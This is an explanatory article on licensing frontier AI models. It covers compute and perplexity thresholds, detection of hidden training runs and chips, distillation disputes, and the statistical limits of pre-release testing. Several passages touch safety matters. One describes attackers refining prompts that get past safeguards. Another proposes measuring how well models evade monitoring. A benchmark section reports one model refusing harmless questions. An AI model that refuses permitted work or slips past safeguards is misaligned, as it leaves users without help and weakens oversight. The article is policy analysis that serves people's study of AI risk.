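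Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the group's capability index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Companies began to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time, although the timing alone does not prove that these caused the acceleration.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A law could instead classify models by what they can do. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The Act's compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, but Caputo expects it to matter more than that suggests, because officials have limited resources and the threshold gives them a definite cutoff.

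The US executive order of June 2026 uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to identify the models it covers. These benchmarks measure danger more directly than a count of training operations does, and they can catch a capable model that took little compute to train. Keeping them secret makes it harder for a company to tune a model to score just below the threshold. But if the company cannot run the tests itself, it may not know whether the order applies until officials have examined the finished model. Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the threshold is sensible. Scores depend on which tools the testers provide and how long they let the model work, and a hacking test reveals little about whether the model could help someone grow a biological virus.

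Capability tests also have to wait for a trained model, whereas a compute threshold can require better security before training starts.

There is also no agreed scale for AI capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has nothing like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of additional heat. Benchmark scores can badly misrepresent the underlying ability. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving. It matters less for licensing, which only requires officials to sort models above or below a line, but they still have to guess where the danger begins.

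### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is available earlier than most capability tests and reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

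On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Companies would make this commitment to one another, but a government could use the same measurements to decide which models need a license.

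Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to perplexity as a limit on three grounds.

A licensing threshold based on loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gap was wider at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences may mean little, but different settings would not easily explain a 22-point gap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A license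 required only for models with a clearly lower loss than GPT-4 could have missed most of what OpenAI released in between.

Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might also change how its software divides text into tokens, or train the model to predict several tokens at once. It could then be unclear whether the company was cheating or had found a better way to train.

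Kaplan's other objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can create alignment problems of its own. They could also keep developing better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues worry that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could use them to catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted.

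They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, and that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data for all the companies. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because efficiency accounts for so much of the recent acceleration. But to use it for licensing, officials would also need to know which level of loss corresponds to which danger. Mowshowitz also quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Loss and capability also change at different rates. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no comparable jump in capability scores.

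Anthropic would combine measurements of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models they perform. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal work would take part. These measurements are more closely related to the reasons for requiring a license than a single number is, but they are much harder to write into law.

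### Thresholds as a first filter

Many supporters of compute thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that officials should use it as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what to require of them. Caputo likewise credits thresholds with keeping the rules narrow and aimed at companies that can afford to comply.

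This defense is convincing if crossing the line has modest consequences. Suppose a developer that crosses it only has to notify the regulator and run a standard set of tests, and the results determine whether the model needs a license. A harmless model above the line then means some paperwork and testing for its developer, while a dangerous model below it gets no scrutiny, which is a reason to set the first line low. This arrangement also partly answers Sacks's objection, because small developers would face the full licensing process only if their models did badly on the tests. His objection would be much stronger if crossing the line meant waiting months for approval.

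Even a low licensing threshold will miss some distilled and modified models. A law could cover these by letting officials bring a particular model under its rules when they have evidence that it is dangerous, as the European Commission can.

Officials can also revise the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria in line with the technology, and the thresholds in Biden's order were to last only until the Commerce Department wrote its own. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a revision that takes 18 months will be out of date by a factor of about 15 when it takes effect. An agency that could change the threshold itself could act sooner, but a company planning next year's training run would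 be less sure which rules would apply to it.

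## Finding the developers and enforcing the rules

Officials can enforce a compute threshold only if they can find the training runs that cross it. Scherer thought AI research might escape their notice because it needs little visible equipment and the people doing it may be scattered. That is still true of much AI work, but training a frontier model from scratch requires large computing facilities.

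### What a frontier training run needs

Companies train frontier models in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States, whose computers can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.246 gigawatts. It has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a standard unit.

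Sites like these cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI finds them using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the group's power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI also projects future capacity, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. If researchers can do this without legal powers, a government should have little trouble finding the largest sites.

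Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an even more concentrated supply chain for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

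### How cloud records could reveal an unreported run

If a company rents chips to train a frontier model without telling the government, its cloud provider will probably notice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 50,000 H100s busy for about two months, and the provider would know who was paying for them even if it could not see the data or the code. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn of unreported training from cloud providers.

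Much frontier training takes place on rented chips. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A law could require cloud providers to check who their customers are and report very large jobs. A customer could try to split a job among several providers, but training across distant sites is harder, and each provider would still see a large order.

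Cloud records are less useful when a developer owns its chips, as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do, because the company would be reporting on itself. Belfield suggests that the largest data centers report their usage to outside auditors. In one method, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run will not respond in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

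Officials would also have to distinguish training from other uses of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. Running a popular chatbot can occupy as many chips as training one. Power measurements may help distinguish development from ordinary use, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

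### Hidden data centers

A developer could try to avoid these checks by putting its own chips in a secret building. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small such a site would have to be to escape notice. The table shows their findings and how long each site would take to reach two common compute thresholds, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? |
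|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 1 month | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1 month | 9.5 months | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | Probably not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | No |

Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A 10-megawatt site often has cooling towers, which look odd on a small building because only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have one. At 1 megawatt, the equipment looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container.

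The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In tests it found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center runs AI, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Electricity records have the same problem, because a steady 10-megawatt load might come from a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified.

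Deliberate hiding makes the search harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult but cannot rule it out.

For now, the sites that are easiest to hide are too slow to train a frontier model. Better algorithms could change that quickly. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in two years a thousand H100s in a building nobody would notice from above could match one of today's runs of 10²⁶ operations in under three months. The cost of renting the chips would fall from about $140 million to $4 million. It could take longer for small developers, who may benefit less from new algorithms.

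Anthropic's recent disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations suggests that the change is already under way. On LessWrong, backslashN called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10²⁶. At that level a secret developer would need 10,000 H100s for most of a year, and a cluster of that size is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

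Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute remained an important foundation for AI development, but that rules should also consider what models can do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. But lowering a threshold tenfold also lets a violator cross it in a tenth of the time or with a tenth as many chips.

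Tracking chips from the factory should remain useful for longer than searching for buildings, because it works however few chips a site has. The hard part is finding the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners but had located the sites of only 15%. About 1.1 million of the remainder were in Chinese hands. Officials could probably trace many of the others, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be hard to hide in one place, since they would need about as much power as Colossus 2, but a small fraction of them would be enough for a secret project.

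### How chips differ from uranium

Belfield would model international enforcement on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors weigh this material, seal containers and check the operator's records against what they find. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and tries to detect when that much goes missing.

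A bomb uses up its fissile material, so a country that wants a second bomb needs more. Chips can be reused for years, so the same 10,000 chips could train a licensed model in the spring and a secret one in the summer, and an inspector who only counted them would find nothing wrong. Inspectors would need to know what the chips had been used for as well as where they were. Once the secret model existed, its owner could also copy it any number of times without more scarce material.

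In other ways chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each of the nuclear goods on an international export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also become outdated, so a country that could no longer buy new ones would fall behind within a few years, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

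Belfield therefore proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. A registry would list every chip, and auditors would check at random that owners still had their chips. Later chips could have built-in features to help with enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers chips that report their location, but cautions that current ones are probably not secure enough to stop an owner from faking the location.

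Nuclear inspectors have missed secret programs. They visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s but did not discover its weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Informants could be just as important for AI, because a large training run requires many engineers, and any of them might talk. A small site needs fewer people, so informants are less likely to expose it.

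### How abilities spread from frontier models

A dangerous developer may not need to train a frontier model. Once a company has trained one, others may be able to get similar abilities by distilling it, stealing it or downloading a competing open-weight model.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. For hacking, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from a British government institute.

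If an AI regulator took as long over an application as the FDA does, an open-weight model with similar abilities would probably be available before the regulator decided. A faster review could still be worthwhile. If a closed model is good at finding software flaws, half a year gives companies time to fix many of them before criminals can download a comparable model. Licensing the most advanced models would therefore delay access to their abilities by people who would misuse them, but would not prevent it permanently.

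Theft eliminates even this delay, because the thief gets the frontier model itself. Using the model takes far less equipment than training it did. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 16 H100s, which draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes. A thief would need many more chips to run thousands of copies at once, so control over chips could limit the scale of an attack. But one copy might be enough to design a weapon or break into a company.

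### The dispute over distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

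The agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from and get around American companies' regional restrictions. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When one route stopped working, their software switched to another. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

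Compute thresholds are poorly suited to catching this, because the Chinese developer needs less compute of its own and the American company's data center is answering customers as usual. The American company is in a better position to notice. The agencies advise AI companies to look for signs such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to share what they learn with one another. They also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. That could harm honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake, and who might not realize their answers were worse.

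The agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. This may be an editing mistake, and it does not affect the claims about the other companies.

In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The US agencies agree that it can be legitimate, but they object to how the companies got access and to their use of restricted abilities. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so much, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

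Outsiders can distill a model only after they can use it. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, a licensing review that delays an American release would delay the Chinese copies too. If it depends mainly on Chinese companies' own research, a long review would mostly help them catch up.

### What a national license can enforce

A country can require approval for any model sold to its residents, wherever the seller is based. The FDA does this with imported drugs, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. A company that wants American or European customers has a strong reason to comply.

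Regulators have much less influence over a foreign developer that puts its weights online for free, because no shipment passes through customs and the developer may have no local office or assets to lose. Officials could forbid domestic companies to use the model. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed a narrower ban that would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

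The chairs identify Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as among the American users of Chinese models. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. A license that delayed American models or made them more expensive could push more customers toward Chinese ones. The government could enforce a ban on Chinese models against companies like Airbnb, which have offices and contracts, but it would have much more trouble enforcing it against a criminal who had downloaded the same model.

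Developers might also leave the country, as Scherer feared. Moving a frontier company is harder than moving a small software business, because it needs a large supply of chips and electricity. If the company still rented chips from Amazon or Microsoft, the US government could make those providers report the work or refuse it, even in a data center abroad. Belfield would require American cloud companies to report large jobs for foreign customers. Most other governments have no such power over the companies that own the chips, so a smaller country enforcing a license would rely much more on developers wanting access to its market.

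The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Export controls can slow a foreign program, but they do not make it follow American safety rules. China also makes its own AI chips, and smugglers have brought in others.

Government programs may be harder to control than private ones. Carpenter and Ezell warn that state-sponsored organizations may build their own systems in places with weaker regulation. Even at home, a civilian agency may have no authority over the armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Similarly, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programs to the IAEA. Licensing can therefore stop a company from selling a dangerous system while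 a military, at home or abroad, develops a similar one in secret.

### Whether strict rules would survive competition

Governments might weaken their rules to attract or keep developers, a pattern often called a race to the bottom. Drug regulation is a counterexample. According to Carpenter and Ezell, European regulators once accepted cheaper trials that measured fewer benefits and risks, and let companies summarize data that the FDA wanted in full. Europe later tightened its rules, and many observers now consider them stricter than America's.

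One likely reason is the size of the American market. A company that wanted to sell a drug there had to run the more demanding trials anyway, so it had less to gain from weak rules in Europe. The same could be true of AI companies that want American or European customers.

Thalidomide was probably another reason. Most of the children it harmed were born in countries where it was on sale, so their governments had to answer for approving it or letting it be sold unchecked. A country with weak AI rules might instead gain jobs and tax revenue while criminals used its models against people elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell argue that common international rules are probably far more important for AI than for medicine because the harm can spread so widely. Agreement may also be harder to reach for AI, since governments see it as a source of military strength and seldom saw medicine that way.

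The European example also involved a long delay. West Germany waited until 1976, fifteen years after its pharmacies stopped selling thalidomide, to pass a law requiring proof that new drugs worked. Open-weight developers currently catch up with the frontier in about half a year, so countries with strict rules could not wait that long for others to follow.

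## Testing before release: self-driving cars and general-purpose AI

Even a country that can enforce a licensing requirement has to decide what a developer must prove to get a license. Regulators have faced this problem with self-driving cars, which can kill people but perform only one task.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes *n* trials without failing. It might still fail one day, but the clean run limits how often it plausibly could. If every trial has the same chance *p* of failure, and no trial affects another, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

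(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need over 50% more trials to make the same claim.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

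The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are easier to measure, since reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths. About 4 million injury-free miles would show that a car's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

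Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release, and that safer cars would be even harder to assess because they would crash less often. They called for new testing methods and for rules that could change as evidence came in. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that people will die in ordinary crashes while regulators wait for a nearly perfect car.

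### Self-certification, type approval and staged permits

The United States does not license new car designs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, and manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet them, as NHTSA (2020) explained in a notice on compliance testing. The agency can test cars already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. But its standards do not measure how well software drives. If a car has ordinary controls and meets the standards, the company needs no federal permission to operate it without a driver.

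The federal government has been loosening the rules that assume a human driver. NHTSA has proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that only software can drive, though these vehicles would still have to stop within the required distances (*Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). NHTSA is also developing performance rules for automated driving, according to Just Auto. Companies that want to deploy unconventional vehicles sooner can seek an exemption, and NHTSA has asked for comments on how that process should work (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026).

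The European Union uses type approval, which is closer to how regulators treat aircraft. A manufacturer must get a national authority to approve a design before selling it, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. In 2022 the EU adopted technical rules for approving fully automated driving systems. Officials review how the company manages safety and the results of simulations, track tests and road tests.

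Type approval can catch a dangerous design before anyone buys it, while self-certification leaves more faults for the public to discover. But European officials cannot require 275 million miles of test driving either, so their decision depends heavily on whether the company's own methods are sound.

California issues permits in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then may apply to use them commercially. Rules adopted on April 28, 2026 require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, which California had excluded until then, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also prepare a safety case. The new rules do not change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements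 for robotaxi operators, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The required mileage proves very little on its own. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash is consistent with an underlying rate of one crash every 17,000 miles or so. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. Even 500,000 crash-free miles, the requirement for heavy vehicles, would not show that those vehicles crash as rarely as human drivers do.

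California's system depends more on limiting the damage while a company gathers evidence. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a fleet's size, where and how fast it drives, and in what weather. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. In an emergency, local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct any already there to leave within two minutes.

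### The Cruise suspension

The DMV had used its powers against a major company before it wrote these rules. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over, and the car dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

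Cruise met with the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order, the company did not disclose that the car had tried to pull over after the collision. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees tried to show officials the full video, but that internet problems interfered and nobody described the dragging aloud.

On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, effective immediately. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. According to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*, Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the department had effectively sent it back to the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

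Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver by then, but the software still handled this unusual accident badly. The DMV could stop the service in a day because it knew who ran the cars and where they were, but it took three weeks to act, partly because it relied on the company for information about what had happened. A regulator of AI models would often depend on the developer in the same way, for logs and test results that no one else has.

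### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now provides the best evidence on how safe driverless cars can be. It completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the company's count, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. That works out to about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

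Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in the RAND report, but says it still cannot draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths alone. The RAND figure applies only if there are no deaths, and a fatal crash counts no matter who caused it. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars.

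A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, supports Waymo's main claim. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Compared with human drivers, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

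The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and no other company volunteers its mileage. The researchers also had to read hundreds of crash reports to remove duplicates and trivial bumps. *Rise of the machines*, their study, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

Waymo's averages come from cities that get little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. It also combines many versions of the software, because splitting the data would leave too few miles to judge each one. An average can hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some of them drove past stopped school buses.

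Waymo assesses new software before release using simulations and other tests as well as driving. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Kalra and Paddock had asked for these kinds of methods, though a simulation's accuracy is limited by its model of other drivers.

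### Why staged permission suits cars

A self-driving car's task is narrow enough that a record of safe driving in a city is good evidence that its next trip there will be safe. Crashes leave damaged vehicles and injured people, so someone usually notices them. Governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, so officials can compare self-driving cars with human drivers. If a fleet causes too much harm, the company can take it off the road.

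An early mistake is unlikely to be catastrophic, because a few hundred cars that each drive slightly worse than people will cause only a few extra crashes before someone notices. A security flaw is more likely to be catastrophic, because a hacker who took over a whole fleet could make every car dangerous at once. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new source of crashes, but testers would learn almost nothing about that risk from millions of miles of safe driving.

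### Tasks without limits

General-purpose AI has no natural unit of testing like the mile. The same model may edit a recipe, diagnose a fault in a power station and plan a long series of actions on a company's computers. Testers can sample these tasks, but the results apply only to similar tasks, and users keep inventing new ones.

Even if the tasks were all alike, proving that serious failures were rare would take an enormous number of trials. To be 95% confident that a model fails dangerously in no more than 1 in 10 million tasks, a regulator would need to see 30 million trials without a dangerous failure. A model that failed at exactly that rate would still fail dangerously 100 times a day if people used it for a billion tasks a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion trials without a dangerous failure, as many tasks as people would give the model in three days.

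The same arithmetic applies to any rare event. To show that a disaster happens less than once a century, testers need the equivalent of 300 years of normal use without one. The calculations engineers use for reactors and aircraft do not help here, because a neural network's weights are not separate parts with known functions and failure rates.

### Attackers who choose the inputs

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but less so when people deliberately interfere with the cars. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

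Language models accept almost any text, which gives attackers far more to try. Suppose one prompt in 10 billion gets past a model's safeguards and makes it help with a weapon. Thirty million random test prompts would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker would study what had worked on other models, and perhaps use software to improve each attempt, instead of choosing prompts at random. A successful prompt might then work almost every time, and the attacker could post it online. How often the model gave dangerous help would depend on how many people used the prompt, which nobody could measure before release.

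### Consistency on simple questions

A high average score can hide unreliable behavior even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the prompts into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

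Each model answered every prompt six times without using tools. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often each model would be right on a single try and how often it would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The table gives both estimates for some of the models.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
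| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five most consistent models each scored about 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter consistency measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency. About 4 points of its shortfall came from refusals to answer harmless questions, which the researchers counted as failures.

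Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were on a few prompts that it almost always got wrong. As a result, it passed 92.4% of the families. It would have passed only about 70% if each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong. Repeating a question therefore adds much less evidence than asking a new one, and a regulator that wanted 30 million clean trials would need close to 30 million different tasks.

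A model that failed one prompt in a family of similar questions was also only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt but rarely failed the other three. Someone who had tested only those three might have concluded that the models could do the task.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in interpreting images, such as miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or gave the usual answer to a familiar puzzle despite a changed detail. A good score on a well-known test may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model handles a slightly different problem at work.

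The failure rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that had already caused at least one model to fail. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right, which is worse than the best models did on the full set. But copies of one model all share the same weaknesses, unlike people, who tend to make different mistakes from one another.

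Grading would also be difficult at the scale a regulator needs. Kelly and colleagues had a model grade the answers, and a later check suggested that about 0.3% of all answers were marked wrong but might have been right. An error rate that low hardly affects a ranking, but in 30 million trials of a flawless model it would produce about 90,000 false alarms. A grader that missed real failures would be worse, since it could make a dangerous model look safe.

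The exam covers single questions, but agents may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. It may notice and correct some of its errors, but it could delete a file or send a message before it notices a mistake.

### Harms without a known rate

Some of the worst possible harms from AI have never happened, so officials have no equivalent of a crash rate to compare a model with. Chatbots came into widespread use in late 2022, and by the rule of three, four years without an AI-caused catastrophe would still be consistent with an average of three every four years. Even that weak conclusion holds only if the risk has stayed the same while the models have become much more capable.

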